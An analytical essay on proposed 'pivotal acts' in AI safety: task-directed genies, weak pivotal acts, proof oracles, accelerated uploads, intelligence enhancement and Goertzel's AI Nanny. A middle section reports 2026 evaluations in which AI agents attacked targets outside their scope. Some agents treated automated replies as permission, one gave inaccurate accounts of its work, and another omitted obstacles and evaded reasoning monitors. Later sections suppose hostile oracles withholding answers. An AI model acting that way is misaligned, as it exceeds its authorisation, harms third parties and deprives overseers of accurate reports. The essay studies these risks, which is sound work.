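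Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, also worries about well-intentioned operators. AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them options that parts of their minds can't resist, like much stronger versions of addictive video games. Even an AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. People who used AI to find out what they most wanted could end up searching for inputs that make their own judgment fail.

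The participant who wrote the sample order had assumed highly competent and cautious operators, who would use the AI to prevent problems of this kind. Another participant replied that this assumption makes a failure of human judgment less likely but leaves the plan just as reliant on that judgment. This seems right, because a task-directed AI leaves long-term thinking to people, and the more narrowly its designers limit it, the more depends on the quality of that thinking. But people who still make the decisions can change their minds, whereas a sovereign AI with slightly wrong goals might never let them.

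### Asking people or predicting them

Christiano thought this reliance on people was also too slow. He preferred an AI that predicts its users' orders to a genie that asks for them. In his exchange with Yudkowsky under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, he expected a genie's need for human involvement to "rapidly become impractical", because people making a difficult decision would need advice from other AI systems, which would in turn need people to make decisions for them.

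If each decision requires ten pieces of AI advice, and each piece depends on a human decision that requires ten more, then after three rounds a single decision has required 1,110 others. Christiano therefore feared that human effort would grow exponentially, which is much worse than a fixed increase of, say, a hundredfold, and that a genie would be operating "at an incredible disadvantage".

This kind of disadvantage matters most when there are competitors, and a successful pivotal act would remove many of them. The operators could perhaps accept a slow and closely supervised AI after the act, but they could hardly do so before it, while they had only a short lead.

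Christiano also thought that prediction would add little danger. He argued that an AI guessing its user's orders would not guess one that predictably led to the user's death, since ruling out such an order takes no subtle understanding of human values. Most other errors would make the AI do something people didn't quite want, which he considered regrettable but very different from a powerful AI pursuing alien goals. He set aside one exception, in which the AI suspects that it is in a simulation where an adversary is about to replace the user, and so predicts the adversary's orders.

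Yudkowsky replied that most genies people would want to build could not predict reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI reasonably guesses that the tenth does too, but it contains white ones. The AI had no data pointing to this error, which is obvious to the person.

His other example is a remark that a person makes in about one round out of a hundred. The best guess each time is that the person won't make it, so an AI that always acts on its best guess never takes the remark into account. In a worldwide halt, the remark might be "not that one, a hospital depends on it". The AI would approve a hundred shutdowns in a row, when a real operator would have stopped about one. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice the remark was overdue, but thought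 that a system with only a partial understanding of people might not.

Christiano suggested that people are needed only while they can do things the AI can't, such as understanding other people. Yudkowsky agreed about early genies but thought later ones would still need people for questions that facts alone don't settle, such as what to value and how to respond to blackmail.

By the end, both mostly accepted that a genie with accurate enough predictions could skip most of the consultation, but they disagreed about how accurate the predictions would be. For a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's caution seems the better guide to the few largest decisions, because the AI would be an early one and a wrong guess might be irreversible. Christiano's objection is stronger for decades of daily enforcement. Tired operators would let the AI guess more and more of their answers, until it was close to a sovereign,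 enforcing a worldwide halt on its own judgment of what they would have wanted.

### Whether present-day agents keep to their orders

A bounded order is useful only if the AI respects the bounds. In 2026, researchers gathered evidence on whether language model agents do so. These agents carry out long assignments with little human help. They aren't task-directed AIs in Arbital's sense, but many of their assignments have clear limits.

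In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models that had access to the live internet. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in 10 of these runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

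AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could cause real harm. AISI also switched off the classifiers, the filters designed to block unsanctioned activity. It instructed the agent only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

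In 29.2% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result is weaker evidence than the other two because AISI ran fewer tests on that model.

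Vague instructions explain only part of this. When AISI reworded them to confine the test explicitly to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still carried out a full attack now and then on simulated targets that were not on the list. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

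GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Being able to check with users was supposed to be an advantage of task-directed AI, but it helps little if nobody reads the questions. Operators tired of approving shutdowns might well set up a similar automatic reply.

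AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. The model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Ordinary customers would also have the filters in place, but the operators of a pivotal AI might not, since they could be ordering the kind of action that such filters are designed to block.

Anthropic's investigation suggests that serious failures are uncommon. In four earlier incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The incidents also raise the problem that even an obedient agent can unknowingly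 cross a boundary if it is mistaken about where it is.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but in AISI's simulations it was worse. Both results could be correct, since they came from different tests, and a model can behave better in most settings but worse in the one that resembles a pivotal act.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

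The same model had become better at finishing its work instead of stopping short. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. One company's account of one model is weak evidence for a general tradeoff. But such a tradeoff would be especially troublesome for a pivotal act, because the projects being stopped would put obstacles in the AI's way, and the AI would have to overcome them while staying within its operators' limits.

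OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Operators would depend on such reports to know whether a halt was complete.

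Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This is a reasonable precaution while nobody can be sure that a model will stay within its scope, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI that had to act directly against projects all over the world.

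## Whether an AI too weak to be dangerous could be strong enough

An AI that goes beyond its orders is much less worrying if it is too weak to do great harm. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* restates the hope that designers can limit a task-directed AI's power to what its task requires. In the extreme case, the AI would be passively safe, and flaws in its impact penalty or its orders would matter much less.

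Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts that a passively safe AI could perform.

### The argument against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in several separate items of his list. Together they make this argument:

1. A pivotal act has to stop every group that could build a world-destroying AI, including groups that don't want to be stopped.
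2. If people could do this with the abilities they have, they could do it now, without waiting for advanced AI.
3. They can't, so an AI would have to supply an ability that people lack.
4. An AI with such an ability could do great harm if its aims were wrong.
5. Therefore no AI that could perform the act is passively safe.

He finds that proposals for safe uses of AI usually fail because the task requires dangerous thinking or, more often, because completing it would not stop others from building dangerous AI. He notes that a sponge is also very safe, to illustrate that safety alone is not enough.

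The argument has a gap, which is easier to see if we pretend that ability is a single number. Let H be what people can do now, P the ability that the easiest pivotal act requires, and D the lowest ability at which an AI with bad aims could cause a catastrophe. A weak pivotal act exists if P is less than D. People can't perform a pivotal act now, so P is greater than H, but P could still be less than D. If H is 100 and D is 130, people can't perform an act that requires 115, but a passively safe AI could.

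Yudkowsky tries to close this gap from both sides. He puts D low because he thinks anything substantially smarter than its operators is a threat even if they only look at its outputs. He also puts P high. In an online debate with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he said the AI would have to be noticeably better than people at nanoengineering, the design of machines at the molecular scale. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to perform the act themselves.

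Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every superhuman skill is dangerous. Suppose aliens promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thinks people might then save the world with a shallow AI that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns. So his case depends on the claim that no such skill could accomplish a pivotal act in the real world, and his main evidence is that people have looked for such an act and found none.

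This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who found such an act might not publish it. One sympathetic reader of the list said he would keep quiet about any idea he thought would work. Yudkowsky says he has a pivotal act in mind that he doesn't name, though it isn't one a weak AI could carry out.

Yudkowsky also argues that developers could not train a weak AI to carry out a pivotal act. AIs usually learn a skill through a great deal of practice, so developers would need a safe place for the AI to make millions of attempts, and the skill would have to carry over to the real world. Yudkowsky knows of no weak pivotal act that meets these conditions. Developers could not let an AI fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, for example, because other people would notice. Both the AI's skill and whatever keeps it safe would therefore have to work in conditions very unlike its training.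 In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed, but he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before it, which leaves room for weaker AIs to help gradually.

### Burning GPUs and copying strawberries

Yudkowsky tests whether a safety method is strong enough by asking how it would work on a system that could burn all GPUs. In his example, self-replicating nanomachines spread through the open air and melt the chips. He says many clever methods fail this test, either because they suit only systems too weak for the job or because a system strong enough for it would not be easy to align.

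He calls the example a mild overestimate because he believes an easier act exists. If no easier act existed, burning all GPUs would be the correct answer, and he could hardly say he didn't advocate it. The nanomachines would have to hunt down every GPU in a complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to align.

An overestimate puts an upper limit on P. The argument against weak pivotal acts needs a lower limit, so it depends heavily on the overestimate being "mild". Suppose burning all GPUs requires an ability of 200 on the earlier scale. If the easiest pivotal act requires 180, it is far above the danger level of 130. If it requires 120, it is a weak pivotal act, and people who rejected it by comparing it with burning GPUs would have been wrong.

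Yudkowsky's other test is to have the AI put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the strawberry tests whether the AI is capable enough, making the requested object tests whether people can direct it, and stopping afterwards tests whether it accepts limits. Because the result is so small, an impact penalty would mostly apply to the methods the AI used. This makes the task useful for studying the objection that a pivotal act is too hard separately from the objection that it is too large.

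Critics find the strawberry task artificial. The atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere, and the AI would presumably have to invent new technology, so it isn't clear what "nothing else" rules out. A defender suggests putting the supplies in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and requiring the AI not to steer events outside. One critic would prefer to test whether a robot can enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. But a much weaker AI could make the coffee, and people could understand everything it did.

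A better criticism is that caring about people might make an AI fail the strawberry task, because it would have to stand by while nearly two people died every second. If so, the task could be harder to get right than a pivotal act, even if both took similar skill.

### What people cannot do

People already know roughly what copying a strawberry would involve. They would have to solve a very large number of moderately hard problems and make the solutions work together. If a pivotal act is like this, saying that people can't do it might only mean that they can't do it quickly or cheaply.

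Suppose the act takes 100,000 person-years of skilled work. Ten thousand people would need ten years, but Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up within about two years. A million copies of an AI with ordinary human skills could finish in about five weeks, if the work divided perfectly. Each copy would be roughly as dangerous as one skilled person, and none would know anything that a person couldn't learn. But the million copies together would not be passively safe, because the same speed would let them put another 100,000 person-years into something terrible in the next five weeks.

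Yudkowsky thinks the kind of ability matters more than the amount. He says that for people in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been about as impossible as making a million, because they lacked everything that either would require. This is a good reply if a pivotal act depends on unknown science, but a weaker one if the science is mostly known and the labour is missing.

A shortage of money is easier to fix. Ngo expects early AIs to create great wealth before anyone uses them for anything more drastic, and governments could spend it on inspectors or on compensating companies that stop. But money wouldn't help with projects whose owners would refuse any payment to stop.

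People may also be unable to act because they disagree. If all the governments that host chip factories wanted to close them, they could do it without new technology. Ngo suggested using AI to monitor AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Yudkowsky answered that countries don't behave like this, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked, "why not go do this now, if it's possible?"

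This question is a good test of whether people lack a skill, but not of whether they lack agreement. A new inspection tool could make a treaty possible by letting each side check the other, and the history of arms control gives this idea limited support. During a later discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), the researcher Carl Shulman said that verification had worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. He said the biological weapons treaty had no verification provisions because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. Better tools would therefore help only governments that already wanted an agreement.

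Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussion that, if governments controlled all AI training chips, the great powers might keep something like AGI locked up for seven years. He said this could work only if nobody was tempted to make the AI more powerful and everybody knew at what point it became deadly. He thinks AI meets neither condition, since more powerful systems bring more wealth and nobody knows where the danger begins.

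### Ranking plans by the thinking they need

An AI could try to produce the missing agreement by persuading world leaders. Yudkowsky considers this more dangerous than sending out nanomachines, though it sounds much gentler. To persuade leaders who had resisted every human argument, he says, the AI would have to be superhumanly good at manipulating people, which he calls "just about the worst domain to try to align".

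Yudkowsky (2017) had already made this way of ranking plans into a rule in *Minimality principle*. Under his rule, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the next ones from destroying the world. This means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the one with the fewest alarming physical actions.

He applies the same rule inside the AI. If it is dangerous for an AI to search every field at once for ways to reach a goal, designers might confine most of its searches to a single field. Wider searches would be rare and visible, and operators would have to approve them and check the results.

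His comments to Ngo rank some familiar plans in this way:

| Plan | How drastic it looks | Thinking it requires | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade leaders to halt AI | Not at all | Modelling and influencing people better than any human could | About the worst choice |
| Have the AI solve alignment | Not at all | Writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail | Worse than nanoengineering |
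| Build nanomachines for a physical act | Extremely | Molecular engineering | Deadly if it goes wrong, but less dangerous |

He expected the first workable approach to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. The rest would be letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that would kill everyone.

An impact penalty that counts changes in the world could easily rank these plans in the opposite order. Persuading a few leaders causes far fewer physical changes than releasing nanomachines, so the penalty would give an AI a reason to prefer persuasion, which involves the kind of thinking Yudkowsky fears most. Operators who wanted both safeguards would probably have to choose the plan themselves and use the penalty only to make the AI careful in carrying it out.

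Nobody has a way to measure how dangerous a thought is, though, so the ranking depends on Yudkowsky's judgment. Ngo at first thought the opposite, that solving intellectual problems was safer than achieving results in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has results in the world, whatever the programmers call it. The principle also leaves out the harm done by the act itself. If one plan requires slightly safer thinking but destroys the chips in every hospital, operators would have good reason to choose the other.

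### Whether one strong skill brings the others

An AI can be much stronger at some tasks than at others, and this may be the best hope for people who want a weak pivotal act. An AI might design molecular machines far better than any person while being no better than an ordinary human at hacking, deception and long-range planning. It wouldn't be passively safe in the strict sense, because a thief could use its designs to kill people. But it might be unable to plot against its operators, which would remove much of the danger.

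Yudkowsky doubts that the first AI able to do such work would be so lopsided. He says nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well and can't drive blue ones at all, because everything it learns about red cars also works for blue cars. Designers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but then they would be relying on its obedience rather than its weakness. He adds that people design cars although no part of the human brain evolved for it. His claim is about what present methods will produce first, and he expects that people with much better knowledge could build a narrow AI on purpose.

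Ngo thinks humans are a misleading example. Their ancestors lived in harsh surroundings and gained from outmanoeuvring one another. Genes carry very little knowledge, so children must learn almost everything afresh. These conditions favoured ambitious, flexible minds. An AI that trains on mathematics or science is under much less such pressure, so Ngo expects AIs that understand the world better than people do but are less agentic. Roughly, he means that their large-scale motives are weaker and they are less able to pursue them over long periods. He imagined an AI scientist that could work well for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a month.

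Human evolution is a related comparison. Humans came to dominate the planet without having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because human intelligence suits building civilisations better than it suits mathematics, but an AI might have the opposite strengths.

Yudkowsky answered that natural selection rewarded humans for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations, even though selection had never rewarded nuclear engineering. When Ngo asked how much extra reward a nanotechnology designer would get from learning about humans, Yudkowsky replied that abilities can arise without being rewarded.

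The two men came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI could plausibly become superhuman at formal proofs without becoming agentic. He was somewhat more worried about an AI that looked for patterns in data it had no part in collecting, and much more worried about one that designed experiments, which would have to model the world and plan how to learn from it. He would have gladly built the safer kinds, but he knew of no pivotal act they could perform.

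Ngo also suggested an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be a little safer, but said that if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any other change. In a later reply to a summary of the debate, he wrote that an AI that does alignment research better than people is dangerous because of the powerful work it does, not because of how it does it.

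Soares, who moderated the debate, explained that a plan able to bring about one particular future despite many obstacles must contain ways to overcome them, so it is dangerous whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky thinks that having people read the plan before acting on it wouldn't help, because they could foresee all its effects only if the AI were weaker than they are in that field.

Soares's argument is convincing for a long campaign against opponents who fight back. It applies less clearly to technical design work, which may not require overcoming anyone, so the nanotechnology designer is a harder case for Yudkowsky.

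### A nanotechnology designer that ignores people

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the obvious model for an AI that designs nanomachines. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanomachines posed no new kind of problem, people might be able to do it safely with AlphaFold's successor. He said an AI that could design them without ever learning enough to notice humans was one of the more plausible miracles that could save the world, but he didn't expect it to happen.

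When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold can't invent the new concepts a nanoengineer would need, or use them if it had them. He thought an AI that could do both would have to discard rules that had worked before, find new ways to represent a question and plan how to answer it, all in fields where developers can't supply a billion practice examples. He asked why an AI that powerful wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans.

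Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. They might, for example, train one system to produce the simulated data that another lacked. Yudkowsky replied that if people have too few examples to train a system, they also have too few to train another that makes more.

Other defenders of a narrow designer argue that because humans evolved to resist deception but not to do physics, an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass people in science long before it could fool them. Their opponents answer that people fall for crude deceptions every day, and that an AI able to design nanomachines would probably already be a superb hacker. One defender accepts that the AI's makers would have to watch its internal workings closely and steer what it learned.

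Designers might also keep the AI ignorant of people, as with the behaviorist genie described earlier. In the discussion *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, a commenter suggests hiding enough about human biology and the physical world that the AI couldn't plan a takeover. This approach suits an AI that designs nanotechnology better than most pivotal systems, since it can work out how molecules behave without knowing about politics.

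A general AI has no separate module for each subject, so designers can't simply turn down one that handles people. Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives the example of thinking about cars and thinking about planes. More ability is also useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to intervene in many different places to stop the AI from seeking it. They would also have to change how they train it, because developers usually train their most capable models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it written by people about people.

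### Evidence from recent systems

Developments since 2021 support parts of both positions. Ngo predicted that shallow methods would work for mathematics, as they had for the board game Go. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of six, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. The specialised systems succeeded first, as Ngo might have hoped, but more general models overtook them within a year.

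Biology systems have stayed specialised for longer. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, and it can't break into a computer or deceive anyone. This supports Ngo's view that a system can have one superhuman skill and no others. But AlphaFold's problem has a fixed form and plenty of data, and Yudkowsky thinks inventing nanotechnology would have neither.

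The evidence on hacking supports Yudkowsky more. In the British government's simulations, described earlier, the newest general-purpose model completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than its predecessors. The results partly reflect the models' readiness to attack, but completing an attack requires skill. Current agents also carry out long assignments with little help, so designers can't count on an AI losing track after a few days, as Ngo imagined.

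These skills need not come from a single underlying ability. Companies train their models to write software and complete long jobs because customers pay for it, and finding a weakness in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. A company that trains a system on many skills at once learns little about whether training it on only some of them would have been enough. A fair test would require spending as much on a narrow scientific system as companies spend on general ones.

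Yudkowsky also allowed that an AI might do science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he thought this unlikely. If today's models work this way, they may be less dangerous than equally skilled human scientists with bad intentions, and P may be lower than he believes.

A team with a lead of only a year or two would not have time to settle this. It would have to use the AI it had already built, which in 2026 would probably be a general model that knew a lot about people and computers. To get a designer that knew little about either, the team would have to start again while its rivals caught up.

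## Candidate tasks examined one by one

Several proposed pivotal acts look much gentler than burning the world's GPUs. An AI might prove theorems, speed up a few researchers, make people smarter, guard the world for a while, or help governments check that nobody is breaking a halt on AI development. To judge any of these, we need to know whether the act would be enough to be pivotal, how large its intended effect and side effects are, what abilities the AI would need, and whether its task would ever end.

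### An oracle that only proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches this design through an imaginary conversation. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and he points out that radio waves leave the chamber. She keeps it from learning about humans, and he replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She cuts its answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob says a hostile AI could pick the policy that helps hostile AIs built later.

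They end with an AI that tries to prove theorems people chose in advance. A checker reads each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees this might be safe, but says it is now useless.

The oracle does well on three of the four questions. It changes almost nothing, because only one bit leaves the box. Its task ends with each theorem. It needs superhuman skill at mathematics, but that skill does little harm if the oracle stays in the box.

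A theorem-proving oracle fails because it would not be enough for a pivotal act. Alice says it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need without also knowing whether it is true, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He guesses that if they had always had the oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be only a week or a month ahead.

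AI has since become very good at proofs, and so far Bob's judgment has held up. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an early version of Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in October 2026, from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and nobody has independently verified the collection. These models also explain their arguments, so they are far more useful to mathematicians than a box that returns one bit. But new results on sphere packing or group theory don't change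 the danger from AI.

Alice's last idea is to let the oracle suggest theorems, such as one that outlines a safe AI design. Bob replies that this gives a hostile AI ample opportunity to hide a deadly trick in future AI designs.

### Getting designs out of the box

The best answer to Bob is in the forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, which describes a way to extract designs without giving the AI any choice about them.

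Suppose people write a mathematical specification of a machine and encode every possible design as a string of 0s and 1s. They could ask the oracle whether any valid design starts with 0, then ask about the second digit, and so on. A design a million digits long takes about a million questions, each with a one-bit answer.

An ordinary proof checker isn't enough for this. The AI can prove "yes" by showing the checker a valid design, but there may be no short proof of "no", so the operators can't tell whether silence means "no" or that the AI is withholding a design. Suppose eight designs fit the specification and one has a hidden flaw. If the operators treat silence as "no", a hostile AI can steer them to the flawed design by staying silent at the right moments.

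The contributor's remedy is an interactive proof, in which the checker puts randomly chosen challenges to the AI, and an AI defending a false answer will almost certainly fail. Computer scientists have proved that this method can verify any claim a computer could check with a limited amount of memory, however long the computer would take. "No valid design starts with 0" is such a claim, since a computer could try every candidate in turn and reuse the same memory. The operators can therefore ask for a unique answer: the shortest valid design or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order.

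The contributor thinks the AI could probably find software vulnerabilities and crack codes, which would bring money and power but wouldn't be pivotal. Designing nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, but the contributor doesn't know whether anyone could write the specification. It is also unclear how much extra work the exchange would require from the AI.

The AI might also still withhold answers, solving the problems that lead its operators towards a harmful plan and pretending to fail at the rest. The contributor considers this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests that the operators could run several different AIs and look for suspicious failures, or decide in advance which question follows each response. The second defence would be difficult, because a team that could write out the whole sequence would already have most of a plan.

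The specification worries me less for its length than for what people might leave out of it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*

A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, a point made in a 2026 paper on software verification. If people ask for a machine that melts GPUs and forget to require that it not damage lungs, the oracle may return a correct proof for a machine that kills people. To prevent this, they would have to list everything the machine must not do, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. And if the operators did build the machine, using it would have as large an impact as burning the GPUs by any other means.

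### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky would use a behaviorist genie, an AI that cannot model minds in detail, to create his fast-running researchers. The genie's task ends once it has built a device that scans the fifty brains and runs them.

At 10,000 times normal speed, one day outside gives each researcher 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

| Time outside | Time for each researcher |
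|---|---|
| One minute | About a week |
| One hour | About 14 months |
| One day | About 27 years |
| One month | About 830 years |

Together the fifty do about 1,370 person-years of work a day. An ordinary institute with 1,370 staff could do as much in a year, but in that time it couldn't complete 27 years of steps that each depend on the one before. Arbital emphasises the advantage of having decades or centuries for unrushed, serial research while everyone else is in a hurry.

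Only the researchers' thinking is sped up. If they train a model on ordinary chips and the run takes a day, they wait 27 subjective years for the result. The plan should therefore help much less if researchers learn mostly from experiments, as Christiano believes, than if theory can solve alignment.

Even a complete solution would protect nobody until the researchers, or the people outside, used it to build a safe AI and dealt with the careless projects. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, counts uploading a human as a pivotal act that doesn't itself require much control over the world. But he adds that every pivotal act he knows of must eventually produce some powerful controlling structure.

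Barring the AI from modeling minds makes it safer but also makes this task harder, because it can't simulate whole human brains as test cases. According to Arbital, it is an open problem how to specify a simulation accurate enough that the simulated person isn't "crazy or psychotic". An AI that can't model minds would have trouble noticing the difference. People would have to run each simulated researcher at normal speed first and talk to them, and some kinds of damage might not show up until years into the simulated life.

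The worst side effect may come from the scanner, because a very detailed brain scan could reveal how the brain's algorithms work and quickly lead to a brain-like AI with bad goals. The Arbital page that counts the fast researchers as pivotal lists such a scan among its existential catastrophes for this reason. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, raises a similar worry in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, where he calls brain-like AI intrinsically dangerous and notes that uploading technology is lagging behind. A team with a lead of a year or two would have to keep its scans secret and hope nobody else made their own.

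The AI itself makes only a small physical change. It builds a scanner and enough computers to run fifty human minds at 10,000 times normal speed, which takes as much computing as 500,000 minds at normal speed. The large change comes afterwards, from the people running on those computers. The operators chose them for their judgment, but within a month each has lived through 830 years, and by then they may know far more than anyone outside and hold views that their old colleagues would find bizarre.

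### Making people smarter

Human intelligence enhancement would make researchers smarter instead of speeding up their work. To be pivotal, it has to produce people clearly smarter than anyone alive. Arbital lists a widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 as only a borderline case, presumably because it would do little for the smartest people.

A rough calculation shows how far current methods are from that bar. Suppose parents choose the best of ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ. The best of ten random draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above average, IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and about half of the score's variation occurs between siblings. The expected gain is

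1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2) ≈ 5 points

Yudkowsky excludes improvements of this size. If IQ followed the bell curve even at the extremes, which nobody can test, the smartest of eight billion people would score about 195, and the act would have to produce someone clearly beyond that.

Yudkowsky has become more interested in human enhancement as he has lost hope in other plans. On Arbital, enhancement was something a limited AI might help people achieve. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and regard smarter humans as one hope for eventually getting past the halt. Enhancement would now come before the powerful AI instead of being its first task.

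The strongest objection to human enhancement is the time it would take. Children enhanced as embryos would need twenty years or more before they could do research, and Yudkowsky expects careless groups to catch up with the leader in about two. Without a long halt to AI development, enhancement would come too late. A treatment for adults would be much quicker, and finding one might be a good task for an AI, but none exists.

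An AI that designs better brains would also need more dangerous knowledge than one that copies them. It would have to learn something about what makes a mind more capable, which copying doesn't require, and that knowledge might also help someone build a more capable AI. Statistical genetics may avoid some of this need, since it can be used to find useful gene variants without knowing how they work.

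The intended effect would begin with perhaps a few hundred people and grow over decades as they did things nobody else could. Some of them might use their ability to build dangerous AI sooner. Changes that pass to descendants are also hard to undo, so a penalty on irreversible effects would be large. The AI could at least finish its task, which ends once a treatment works, but finding out whether the treatment is safe might take a large part of someone's lifetime.

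### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed putting an AI in charge temporarily to give humanity time in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He developed the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Nanny would delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI would transform the world beyond prediction, until people knew how to make it go well.

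Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, by which he means roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to do its job
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- not changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence
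- not doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

He assumes that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that its advance lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage while governments fall further behind in monitoring them. He also thinks a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch the Singularity. He dislikes the idea and compares it to government, which he considers offensive but necessary.

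If the Nanny worked as designed, it would be enough, at least for as long as it stayed in charge. Goertzel compares it to a bright and friendly person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But a commenter on his essay doubted that the Nanny would arrive in time, since somebody else would be building a rival AI while the Nanny's makers were still working on it.

The most serious objection came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building an AI that is friendly to humanity. Goertzel's own list of goals supports them. To obey the rule about majorities, the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of events that haven't happened. It also has to notice when it has misunderstood its goals, and Goertzel admits that it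 might misunderstand that instruction too. The only hard problem it avoids is keeping its goals stable while making itself vastly more intelligent, which is a real but small part of the difficulty.

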